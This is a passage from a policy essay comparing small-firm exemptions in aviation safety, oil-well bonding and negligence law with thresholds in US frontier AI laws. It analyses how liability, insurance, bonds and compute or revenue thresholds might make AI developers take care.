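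Counting customers would work less well for AI than it does for tax preparers. A firm with 4,000 customers on file can leak only 4,000 customers' records, but a model with ten users could write a worm that damages millions of machines. An exemption for AI developers would work better if it depended on what the model can do. Developers would then have an incentive to remove dangerous capabilities in order to qualify, much as the Safeguards threshold gives tax preparers an incentive to delete old files. The compute and revenue thresholds in state AI laws do not create that incentive.

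The division of duties in the Safeguards Rule carries over more easily. A five-person developer has little use for an annual written report to its board, since board members may work alongside the staff. It still needs to assess its model's risks and control who can copy the model's files. For precautions in between, such as outside testing or continuous monitoring of users, the addressable approach would suit small developers well. They could adopt the precaution, or record why it is unreasonable for their product and what they are doing instead. Being unable to afford a precaution would be a weak reason for omitting it if the model were dangerous.

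A list of fixed minimum measures would be clearer still, but someone has to keep it current. The federal health care programme that the EHR Association recommends has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its main guides in 2023. Encryption and passwords change slowly enough that a clinic can manage with a guide from 2023. AI developers could not rely on one that old, because it would leave out most of what can go wrong when a model works for hours on its own and runs commands on other people's computers.

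## Commuter airlines: the end of a lower standard for small aircraft

Most American data-security rules still make some allowance for small firms, but air safety regulators withdrew much of the allowance they had made for small aircraft. Until March 1997, lighter safety rules applied to scheduled flights on aircraft with 30 or fewer seats than to flights on large airliners. Since then, the large airlines' rules have applied to most of these small-aircraft flights. These are government regulations, not the standard of care in negligence, but the arguments about size were much the same.

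### Why small aircraft had lighter rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes American air safety rules, set out the history in *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995). From 1953 the lighter rules applied to air taxis, which carried fewer than ten passengers on demand in aircraft of up to 12,500 pounds. A typical operator worked from a small airport, owned fewer than five aircraft, also gave flying lessons, and was not expected to have the organisation of a large airline.

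In the late 1960s, manufacturers began building aircraft that stayed under the weight limit but held close to 20 passengers. Some air taxi firms used them to run services much like an airline's, more cheaply than the large-airline rules would have allowed. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, large airlines stopped serving many small towns, and commuter airlines took their place. By 1993, aircraft with 30 or fewer seats were carrying about 25 million passengers a year. Parts of the industry kept new designs to 19 seats because larger aircraft had to meet stricter design standards.

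The FAA tightened the commuter rules several times after 1978, but they still differed greatly from the rules for large airlines. At a large airline, a licensed dispatcher checked the fuel, weather and route, and the flight could leave only if the dispatcher and the captain both signed the release. Commuter pilots did most of this work themselves. Some had 15 minutes or less between flights and often had to oversee the baggage as well.

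Commuter pilots could also fly up to 1,200 hours a year, and some in Alaska up to 1,400, compared with 1,000 at the large airlines. Commuter airlines had to give only captains supervised experience on passenger flights, while large airlines had to give it to both pilots. Commuter aircraft with 10 to 19 seats did not need first aid kits or fire-resistant seat cushions.

The economic reason for the difference was fixed costs, as with small clinics. A dispatcher can spend half an hour planning a flight whether it carries 19 passengers or 190. Large airlines usually saved money by training pilots in simulators instead of real airliners, but commuter airlines often did not, because their small aircraft were just as cheap to use. Commuter airlines that trained in their own aircraft usually had to do it at night, when instructors and pilots were tired.

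### The crashes and the 1994 study

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA about the board's study of commuter airlines, it counted 14 fatal accidents, with 56 deaths, on commuter and commuter training flights in the 26 months to January 1994.

One of the aircraft crashed at Anniston, Alabama, in June 1992. Its captain had never worked for a commuter airline and was on his first day of unsupervised duty with the airline. An outside company had trained him, and its instructor did not know the airline's procedures well enough. During the approach the first officer refused to take directions from him, and he did not insist. In January 1994 another crew, approaching Columbus, Ohio, failed to monitor their airspeed and then responded wrongly to a stall warning. The NTSB thought the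 lack of an approved training simulator for that type of aircraft had contributed to the accident.

The NTSB visited 21 commuter airlines and held a three-day public forum for its study. The commuter accident rate had fallen by three quarters since 1980 but was still twice that of the large airlines. The NTSB accepted that the rules did not explain the whole gap. Commuter aircraft fly lower, so they cannot always climb over bad weather, and many of the airports they use have poorer landing aids.

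The NTSB concluded that safety standards should depend on the kind of flight, not the number of seats. It recommended applying the large-airline rules to all scheduled flights on aircraft with 20 or more seats. For aircraft with 10 to 19 seats, it recommended the same rules or their "functional equivalent, wherever possible".

### Two crashes under one name

Passengers had little chance of knowing which rules protected them. Under code-sharing, a large airline sold tickets for a commuter partner's flights as if they were its own, and the partner often painted its aircraft in similar colours. Someone who booked a journey with a large airline might fly the last part on a commuter airline.

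On 31 October 1994 an American Eagle flight crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, killing 68 people. Six weeks later another American Eagle flight crashed at Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, also killing people. According to AVweb's *NTSB Accident Statistics for 1994*, the Roselawn aircraft was flying under the large-airline rules and the smaller Raleigh-Durham aircraft was flying under the commuter rules. Even a passenger who knew about the two sets of rules could not have told from the airline's name which one applied to a flight.

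This weakens Posner's argument that customers can look after themselves. A passenger could have counted the seats and looked up the regulations, but hardly anyone did. The FAA responded that anyone who bought a ticket on a commuter flight was entitled to the highest possible level of safety.

### What the 1995 rule required

The FAA published its rule on 20 December 1995. Airlines had 15 months to move scheduled flights on aircraft with 10 to 30 seats, and on jets of any size, to the large-airline rules, which required licensed dispatchers, fuller operating manuals and more safety equipment. A companion rule, *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995), moved commuter crew training to the large-airline standard and required airlines of both kinds to train crews in working together.

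The FAA estimated that the main rule would cost $117.8 million over 15 years, including $42.9 million for dispatchers. On average, the rule would add 62 cents to a one-way ticket on an aircraft with 10 to 19 seats and 30 cents on one with 20 to 30. The original proposal would have cost $275 million, but the FAA dropped or delayed some of the most expensive equipment. Its total left out a few costs it could not estimate, including that of replacing pilots over 60, whom the large-airline rules did not allow.

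If accident rates did not change, the FAA expected the affected airlines to have 67 more accidents over those 15 years than they would at the large airlines' rate. If the rule had closed the whole gap, it would have cost about $1.8 million per accident prevented. That assumption is too optimistic because weather and airports caused part of the gap, but if the rule had prevented a quarter of those 67 accidents, it would still have cost only about $7 million per accident prevented.

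The exceptions were substantial. Propeller aircraft with nine or fewer seats stayed under the lighter rules, as did helicopters, single-engine aircraft and on-demand flights on aircraft with up to 30 seats. Limits on duty hours did not change either, because the FAA planned to rewrite them for everyone. Airlines had 15 years to fit fire-resistant seat cushions to aircraft with 10 to 19 seats and to make older models meet the rules on take-off performance.

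An airline could also ask for a temporary exemption. It might have to show that it could not comply in time for reasons beyond its control, that the public had no other service, and that it could still fly safely. Failing to plan ahead was not an acceptable reason. Like British employers, airlines could not avoid a precaution merely by saying they could not afford it.

### Did the rule make flying safer?

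The accident figures before and after the change are hard to compare. For 1994, the FAA expected 0.35 accidents per 100,000 departures for commuters and 0.25 for large airlines, according to Aviation Week. These rates include nonfatal accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported a rate of 0.347 under the large-airline rules in 2005. By 2011 that rate was 0.314, while scheduled flights still under the lighter rules had a rate of 0.714, according to *Absolute Zero* (Darby, 2012).

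The two groups no longer contained the same aircraft, so the apparent increase in danger in both could be misleading. According to *U.S. Airline Fatalities Down Substantially in 1997 from Previous Year* (1998), about half the aircraft under the lighter rules had moved to the stricter ones, and those aircraft did an estimated 80% of commuter flying. The large-airline figures now included most of the old commuters, and the commuter figures covered only the smallest aircraft. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Safety Data* warns that this makes it difficult to compare the years before 1997 with later ones.

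Accident rates for single years are also unreliable because accidents are rare. The large airlines' accident rate per flight hour rose by 58% from 1994 to 1995, according to the *Annual Review of Aircraft Accident Data*, before any commuter airline had to switch rules. The longer trend is more encouraging. From 1995 to 2005, the accident rate per departure under the large-airline rules was lowest in 2004 and second lowest in 2005.

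However, commuter flying had already been getting safer for 15 years under the lighter rules. Commuter airlines were also buying larger and more sophisticated aircraft. Large airlines sometimes required their partners to exceed the commuter rules, and American Eagle told the FAA that it already applied the large airlines' limits on flying hours. If the least safe airlines closed, the average safety record would also have improved without any surviving airline becoming more careful, although a rule that drives out unsafe airlines deserves some credit for that.

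Darby (2011) reports in *Nothing Doing* that the aircraft that stayed under the lighter rules had no fatal accidents from 2007 to 2010. They had none in 2011 either. They made too few flights to show that the lighter rules were good enough, but their record is a reason not to credit the 1995 rule with every later improvement.

The rule probably made commuter flying somewhat safer. Crew error contributed to most accidents, and a dispatcher who checks a hurried pilot's calculations should catch some mistakes. The published rates are not enough to work out the size of the effect. A better test would follow aircraft with 10 to 30 seats through 1997 and compare them with aircraft whose rules stayed the same.

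### Small airlines and empty roads

Small operators told the FAA that the rule would ruin them. United West Airlines, which had two jets, said it would have to spend $70,000 a year to train four pilots and would close. Samoa Air's longest flight was 70 miles, and it saw no use for a dispatcher when pilots could get the weather from the control tower. The FAA replied that a scheduled service needed a dispatcher regardless of the length of its flights or the number of its aircraft. It expected few airlines, if any, to give up commuter flying.

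*Commuter and Large Air Carriers* (1995), a report prepared for Congress, warned, however, that some airlines might close or cut services and that some small communities could lose their flights. The number of closures the rule caused is hard to determine. Ramon Lopez wrote in FlightGlobal that 95 regional airlines would need new certificates, while the FAA based its cost estimates on 63 operators in 1996, so even the number of airlines affected is uncertain. The FAA also expected the number of aircraft with 10 to 19 seats to fall from 673 in 1996 to 543 in 2010, and the number with 20 to 30 seats to double. A town might therefore have lost its 19-seat service because of the rule, or because its airline had bought larger aircraft that needed busier routes.

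A more serious objection was that the rule could cause more deaths if higher fares led people to drive, which is much more dangerous than flying. Suppose a flight carries a risk of death of 2 in 10 million, a new rule halves it, and driving the same route carries a risk of 11 in 10 million. If everyone keeps flying, the rule saves one life for every 10 million travellers. But each person who drives instead faces an extra risk of 10 in 10 million, so if 10% of them switch, as many people die as before the rule.

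The FAA answered that passengers will usually pay for safety and that the public tolerates more risk on the road than in the air. The second point is true but doesn't answer the objection, because deaths on the road matter just as much. A better answer is that an extra 62 cents on the fare would be very unlikely to make a tenth of passengers drive instead. The FAA also noted that the recent crashes had cut commuter airline traffic by 12%. Some of those passengers presumably drove, so if the rule restored confidence in small aircraft, it may have taken people off the roads.

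The problem was different in Alaska, where many towns had no road access. An association of Alaskan airlines predicted that fares would rise by 67 to 100%. The FAA rejected a blanket exemption for the state but let a tenth passenger continue to sit beside the pilot of a single-engine Otter on daytime flights in clear weather.

The objection that most changed the rule concerned the aircraft just below the new threshold. Tour operators at the Grand Canyon had switched from aircraft with six to nine seats to safer 19-seaters, and said the new rules would force them to switch back. The FAA's analysis found that many operators of aircraft with 10 to 15 seats would also switch to smaller aircraft if they had to meet the performance rules at once. The GAO's *Safety Standards On Small Passenger Aircraft* had already shown that the smaller aircraft had a worse safety record. The risk that operators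 would switch to these aircraft was the main reason for the 15-year delay in the performance rules. The delay made the threshold less harmful but left passengers on the smallest aircraft with the weakest protection.

### Models instead of aircraft

The FAA's threshold depended on the aircraft, not on the wealth of the company that flew it. An independent firm with two 19-seaters had to hire dispatchers, while a partner of one of the largest airlines could fly a nine-seater without them. A similar AI law would base duties on the model and its use, regardless of who developed it. A revenue threshold like those in some state AI laws would have exempted the firm with two aircraft.

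AI also has an equivalent of code-sharing. A bank's customer may type a question into the bank's app and receive an answer from a ten-person start-up's model. The customer cannot tell who made the model, let alone whether a lower standard applies to it. The NTSB wanted large airlines to audit their commuter partners' training and maintenance regularly, and a bank that puts its name on a start-up's chatbot could reasonably audit the start-up in a similar way. But this would not protect people who never use the app. Unlike passengers, who know they have boarded an aircraft, the owner of a computer damaged by an AI-written worm may never learn which model wrote it.

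An AI threshold could also push customers towards less safe products, as the ten-seat line threatened to do at the Grand Canyon. If a law makes a well-tested large model expensive, a company may switch to a smaller one that nobody has tested. Regulators should therefore check what people would use instead before setting the threshold. Some basic duties for models below it would reduce this risk.

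The FAA's timetable may be the most useful part of the rule for small developers. Airlines had to adopt precautions against human error first, because these were fairly cheap and likely to prevent accidents soon. They had longer to replace equipment, in some cases fifteen years. The law could likewise require a small AI developer to test for known dangers and restrict access to its model at once, but give it a year to build a more secure computing system. Fifteen years would be far too long for AI, and even a year would be too long if the model were already dangerous enough to need the secure system.

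## Texas oil wells: firms too small to pay for the harm they cause

The FAA could stop an airline from flying without a dispatcher, but a negligence case usually comes after the accident, and the threat of damages does less to deter a company with little money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how people and companies behave when they cannot pay in full for the harm they may cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. They may therefore take too little care, or take up dangerous work that they would avoid if they had to bear its full cost. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

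The AI developer in the earlier example could spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that halves a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss. Reasonable care requires the safeguard. But if the developer has only $3 million, ignoring the standard gives it a 1% chance each year of losing that $3 million, an expected cost of $30,000 a year, while complying costs $2 million a year. A developer that cares only about money will leave the safeguard out.

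Under negligence, the developer would buy the safeguard if it had more than $200 million, since a 1% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $2 million. So a company can be far too poor to pay for a $1 billion accident and still have good reason to take care. This is an advantage over strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless. Under strict liability, the safeguard would only cut the chance of having to pay from 1% to 0.5%, so the developer would need more than $400 million for it to be worth buying. Shavell found that this pattern holds generally. More companies find it worthwhile to take care under negligence, because meeting the standard frees them from liability altogether.

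These calculations leave out founders who would hate to hurt anyone and managers who fear prison. A promising start-up may also value its future profits at far more than the $3 million in its bank account. But the calculations show why an objective standard could have almost no effect on some of the developers it covers, even if every court applied it perfectly.

### The argument for requiring less

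In *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, Ganuza and Gomez (2003) argue that a court can get such a company to take more care by lowering the standard of care. Suppose the developer with $3 million could also run a $20,000 test that cuts the annual chance of the $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.9%. The test would prevent $1 million in expected harm, but it would save the developer only $3,000 a year (0.1% of $3 million), so the developer won't run it to protect its own money. The ordinary standard doesn't give it a reason to run the test either, because it would still be negligent if it omitted the $2 million safeguard.

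If the court required only the $20,000 test, the developer would run it, because the expected cost of being negligent is $30,000. The test would prevent $1 million in expected harm, whereas a $2 million standard would lead this developer to take no precautions. Ganuza and Gomez would have courts require either the ideal level of care or the highest standard the defendant would choose to meet, whichever is lower. For this developer, the limit is about $30,000. The purpose of the rule is to protect victims, not to be fair to poorer defendants.

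The gain from a lower standard can be large. In one of Ganuza and Gomez's examples, each further reduction in the chance of an accident costs more than the last. If the possible loss is $10 million and the company has $2 million in assets, the ideal level of care costs $2.3 million and brings the chance of an accident down to 10%. If the court requires that much, the company would rather be negligent, spending about $700,000 to protect its own assets and leaving the chance at 50%. If the court instead required about $1.7 million of care, the company would just barely find it worth complying, and the chance would fall to 18%.

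The argument holds only if the company's assets are fixed and a court can verify them after the accident. The company must also know the standard in advance and be confident that meeting it will prevent liability. If the company meets the standard, its victims will recover nothing, but this matters less than it seems because $3 million would have paid only 0.3% of a $1 billion loss.

If courts cannot adjust the standard to each company, the best single standard depends on how wealth is distributed among companies. Imagine 100 developers, each able to cause the $1 billion loss. Ten are rich, and the other 90 have $3 million each. If the law requires only the $20,000 test, all of them run it, and society gains $98 million a year after paying for the tests. If the law requires the $2 million safeguard, only the ten rich developers comply, and the net gain is $30 million. If 40 developers were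 rich, the higher standard would be better, with a net gain of $120 million, even though it would have no effect on the other 60.

### Would the accident have happened anyway?

Dari-Mattiacci (2004), in *Soft Negligence And Cause In Fact*, objects that the calculation leaves out the victim's need to prove that the company's carelessness caused the harm. When this requirement is included, a lower standard still works for precautions that make accidents less severe, but not for those that make them less likely.

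The $20,000 test makes an accident less likely, so the objection applies to it. Of every ten accidents that happen without the test, nine would have happened with it. If courts can identify the one that the test would have prevented, skipping the test costs the developer an expected $3,000, not $30,000. That is less than the price of the test, so the developer will skip it. If courts can't identify that accident, a victim will struggle to show that the missing test was probably the cause, and the developer may never have to pay.

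A $20,000 emergency shut-off, by comparison, would limit the damage from an escaped worm to $900 million instead of $1 billion. Without it, every accident does an extra $100 million of damage, for which the developer is liable. The developer can pay only $3 million, but it would lose that amount in every accident, so its expected cost without the shut-off is again $30,000, and it will buy the shut-off. A lower standard for poor developers therefore makes more sense for shut-offs, limits on how fast a model can act, and plans for warning users than for tests meant to prevent accidents.

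### Staying small on purpose

The assumption of fixed assets is harder to defend for companies. Ganuza and Gomez concede that their rule does not work when companies can manipulate their assets, for example by giving a risky project to a subsidiary with little capital. They think the rule suits everyday activities such as cycling and gardening, where people don't give away their savings so that they can take less care.

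Under the lower standard, a large AI company could move the dangerous model into a subsidiary with $3 million and replace a $2 million safeguard with a $20,000 test. The ordinary standard already rewards this move, because the subsidiary could go without the safeguard and be negligent at an expected cost of $30,000. The lower standard therefore adds only $10,000 a year to the reward. More importantly, the subsidiary would now be obeying the law, so its victims would have no claim against it and no judgment that they could ask the parent company to pay.

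Ganuza and Gomez (2011) later went further in *Soft Negligence Standards and the Strategic Choice of Firm Size*, arguing that softer standards lead companies to choose to be larger. This makes sense if the soft standard applies to everyone. A large company that has to run only the $20,000 test can cheaply protect all its assets from liability, so it has little to gain from a subsidiary. But it has no legal reason to buy the $2 million safeguard, which it would have bought under the ordinary standard. If the standard instead rises with each company's wealth, growth becomes expensive again.

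There is some evidence that companies split up to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that make people ill many years after exposure. The eventual damages can be enormous, and the delay gives a company time to avoid paying them, for instance by handing the hazardous task to a separate firm. In a book chapter with the same title, they connect changes in liability rules in the early 1970s with substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. They conclude only that divestiture may be a significant problem. Small firms enter an industry for many reasons, including lower costs, so a pattern in entry rates cannot show what any one company intended.

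### Texas requires a bond

Texas offers better evidence because the state changed its rules for thousands of oil and gas companies at known dates. Some of these companies were very small. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, a fifth of the 8,235 operators that produced oil or gas there between 1996 and early 2002 had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, while the largest had about $2.3 billion.

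An operator must plug (seal) a well at the end of its productive life, because an open well can pollute groundwater and leak methane. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). A company that earns $27,000 a year may find it easier to go bankrupt, leaving the state with an orphan well.

In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to put up financial security. Most would use a bond, an outside company's promise to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the operator doesn't meet its obligations. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, sets the amount in *Individual & Blanket Performance Bonds Letters of Credit or Cash Deposits* (2005) at $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. An operator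 could instead choose a bond of $2 for every foot of its wells' total depth, so one with a single 5,000-foot well would need a bond of $10,000 rather than $25,000.

These sums are small, but an operator had to persuade someone to guarantee its obligations. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of a bond depended on the operator's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record. A careless firm with no money would therefore find a bond expensive, even though the threat of a court judgment had never deterred it.

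Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the bond requirement, which began in March 2002. Each operator had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The Railroad Commission had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply. For a year, Boomhower could compare operators that already had bonds with similar operators that did not need them yet.

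Many small firms left. About 15% of operators closed in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9% the year before and 5.5% the year after. The rate rose from 16.5% to 28% among the smallest fifth of operators and stayed at 7% among the largest fifth. Louisiana, which had not changed its rules, had no similar jump.

In a normal year, the smallest three fifths of firms also transferred about 9% of their leases (sites with one or more wells) to new operators, but in the year of the change they transferred 15.6%. The rate for their best leases more than tripled, from 3.9% to 12.8%, while the rate for the largest firms' leases stayed about the same. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. The smaller firms' output fell by about 5% as they became bonded, and some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower thinks some of that lost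 production may have done more harm than good.

Closing firms together left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Their orphan wells per lease fell from about 0.08 to 0.025. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23% per lease, with the improvement among small firms and no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

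The figures for orphan wells and violations are the most convincing because they can be matched to individual operators. Half the blowout records lacked a reliable identifier, so Boomhower had to use statewide totals, and the fall in blowouts may have had other causes. Some of the improvement came from bad firms leaving and some from the remaining firms behaving better. This difference matters when designing a rule for AI, even if it hardly matters to a victim, because a rule that works mainly by closing small companies has different drawbacks from one that makes them careful.

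Boomhower estimates that one orphan well causes roughly $120,000 in damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, and warns that the estimate depends on strong assumptions. At that figure, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would prevent about $19 million in damage a year.

### Why Texas still has orphan wells

Even with the bonds, Texas had nearly 8,900 orphan wells, at least eight of which had burst with brine since the previous October (Texas Tribune, 2025). *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the cost of plugging and cleaning up orphan wells has reached a record $202 million, and attributes the rise to more wells, deeper wells and higher prices.

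The size of the bonds is one likely reason. Under the 2005 amounts, an operator with 99 wells could cover them all with a $50,000 bond, or about $505 per well, which is too little to plug a well at any recent price. A bond that small can keep out the worst firms, but the state still has to pay most of the bill if a bonded operator fails.

Another reason is that larger firms can sell a well before it becomes a burden. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023 in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. Wells with little revenue left were especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had stayed with the same operator. The gap was about 9 points between wells that large firms sold to small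 ones and wells the large firms kept.

Some of these sales probably have a legitimate business reason. A small firm with low costs can keep an old well going after a large one would have given up, and wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. But small firms are also the most likely to go out of business before paying to plug the well. AI companies could similarly sell an old model, with its customers and known faults, to a start-up that has no money to fix it. In Texas, the seller of a well stays responsible for it until the buyer has posted its own financial security. This is a partial remedy, but it would be easy to apply to AI models.

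A bond for AI would be harder to design than one for oil wells. The cost of plugging a well falls within a known range, and plugging it ends most of the danger. If a developer goes bankrupt after releasing an open model, the state can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### What else could make a small developer careful

A minimum asset requirement is the policy most similar to the bond. If the law allowed only companies with more than $200 million in assets to release a model like the one in the example, every company in the market would have a reason to buy the $2 million safeguard. Shavell objects that such a requirement excludes too many people. A chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but with such a small probability that the expected loss is only $100,000. An owner who could easily pay $100,000 would have to stay out of the market for lack of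 $2 million.

Compulsory insurance is easier on such an owner, who would pay a premium based on the expected loss. If the AI developer in the earlier example were strictly liable and fully insured for the $1 billion, a fair premium would be $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it. An insurer that can check for the safeguard therefore gives the developer a good reason to spend the $2 million. A developer whose product isn't worth the combined $7 million a year would close, and it should, because the product costs the public more than it is worth.

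If the insurer cannot check how much care each developer takes, it charges everyone the same premium, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to take care. Without insurance, the developer would at least have its own $3 million to protect. Shavell (2005) similarly argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they can't.

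An insurer could probably verify that an AI developer has a working shut-off, has paid for outside tests and restricts who can copy the model's files. It would have more trouble finding out whether engineers investigate a strange result or ignore it just before a launch. Shavell made a similar distinction for the nuclear plant, where an insurer can see a safety device more easily than it can judge the operators' training. Even an honest insurer may set the wrong price, because it has no record of past accidents to work from.

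The coverage limit on an AI developer's insurance matters as much as the price. Suppose the developer with $3 million buys $10 million of cover. If its chatbot causes a $5 million loss, the insurer pays it all, and the developer loses nothing except perhaps a cheaper renewal. If its model causes the $1 billion loss, the victims share $13 million, or 1.3% of what they are owed, and the developer goes bankrupt just as it would have without insurance. A modest policy can therefore weaken the incentive to prevent ordinary accidents and do almost nothing about catastrophes. A policy that excludes the main danger, such as cyberattacks by the model, would be worse, because the developer could show customers a certificate of insurance that did not cover the harm they feared. A law that requires AI developers to buy insurance would have to specify which harms it must cover and for how much.

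Small companies also have a reason not to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example of the person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000, 70% of the premium for full coverage would go toward the $70,000 that the person would not have to pay if uninsured.

Making parent companies pay for their subsidiaries' accidents discourages them from splitting up to avoid liability. A parent with $10 billion could no longer limit its losses to $3 million by moving the model into a subsidiary with only that much. But an independent start-up has no parent to pay. A court or legislature could make the start-up's lenders pay instead, since they have money and some control over what it does, but this can make accidents more likely. Ganuza and Gomez describe a 1995 model by Rohan Pitchford in which lenders respond by charging more interest. The borrower then keeps less if all goes well, so it has less reason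 to be careful.

Lenders also complicate bonds and damages, because a start-up could pledge everything it owns to a bank, which would normally be paid before accident victims in a bankruptcy. Texas avoids this with a law that puts the state's claim for environmental costs ahead of secured lenders' claims. Without a similar law for AI accidents, a developer with $3 million in equipment might have nothing left for its victims.

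Safety rules enforced before any harm occurs avoid most of these difficulties. If a regulator can forbid the release until the developer has installed the safeguard, it doesn't matter that the developer has only $3 million. Shavell names two limits of such rules. The regulator has to know which precautions are worth having, which is a lot to expect in AI. And a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains. In the example, the safeguard still leaves $5 million a year in expected harm. A developer whose product is worth $3 million a year would still have $1 million left after installing the safeguard, so it would keep operating, although society as a whole would be better off if it stopped.

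No single remedy is good enough, and Shavell suspected that a combination would work best. For small AI developers, that might mean enforced minimum precautions for dangerous models, insurance for accidents of a size that insurers can price, and liability for parent companies to discourage thinly funded subsidiaries. The Texas results suggest that requiring even modest financial security can change behaviour a good deal, but also that some small companies will close and that legislators must revise the required amounts as costs rise.

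### Large developers can be judgment-proof too

A company is judgment-proof when it could do more harm than its assets can cover. Small companies reach that point sooner, but a frontier developer can reach it too. A worm that did $5,000 of damage to each of 40 million machines would cause $200 billion in damage. That is more than ten years of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 annualized rate of about $19 billion.

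A developer with $50 billion could have the same reason to skip a safeguard as the start-up with $3 million. Suppose its model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a safeguard costing $400 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected harm a year, so reasonable care plainly requires it. But a developer that skipped it would expect to pay only $100 million a year in damages (0.2% of $50 billion). The developer would need more than $200 billion before its expected damages exceeded the cost of the safeguard.

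A court that consistently applied the argument for a lower standard would also excuse one of the richest companies in the world from a $400 million safeguard, because the company would only obey a standard costing up to $100 million. Few people who want gentler treatment for start-ups would accept that result. Insurance and bonds would not help much, because an insurer that promised to pay $1 trillion would probably be unable to pay it. For harm on this scale, rules enforced before a release are the main remedy left, and a developer's size is no reason to exempt it.

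## State frontier AI laws: thresholds of compute, cost and revenue

In 2024 California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers of very expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state could have enforced this duty before a model had hurt anyone, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws that put most of their duties on the largest developers.

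### Reasonable care in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that retrained someone else's covered model would have counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $200,000 adapting an open model would have had no duties as a developer. The company that first trained a covered model would have had to address in its safety tests what could happen if someone modified the model later.

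Before training began, a covered developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The court would also have compared the protocol with those of "developers of comparably powerful models". These factors would have been relevant but not conclusive, much like evidence of custom in an ordinary negligence case.

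The factors did not include the developer's size, although American data-security law does include it. A 30-person start-up whose model matched OpenAI's best would have been compared with OpenAI.

SB 1047 also based its maximum fines on the model's training compute, regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer could be fined up to 10% of the market price of that compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later violations. The maximum first fine was therefore $10 million for a model trained on $100 million of compute and $100 million for one trained on $1 billion. A court also had to hold related companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, such as by using a thinly funded subsidiary, and this would stop the state from collecting.

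Earlier drafts of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. In August 2024, legislators changed this to reasonable care, which concerns the developer's conduct rather than the model itself. A developer that had run every known test and still could not tell whether its model was safe could not have given reasonable assurance, but it might have met the reasonable care standard. The change probably mattered less than it seems, because the final bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

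In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This is a good objection to the bill's thresholds, but it gives little reason to reject its duty of reasonable care. Negligence law already requires reasonable care from developers of every size, and the legislature could have extended the bill's version of that duty to smaller models.

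Another weakness of the cost threshold was that a state agency could have adjusted the $100 million only for inflation, whereas from 2027 it could have changed the compute threshold. If a company had found a way to train an equally dangerous model for $60 million, the agency could not have brought that model under the law.

### Three laws about disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two states' laws. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of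 frontier developers.

All three laws apply to frontier developers, which are those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only harm that the model contributes to in certain ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

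| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
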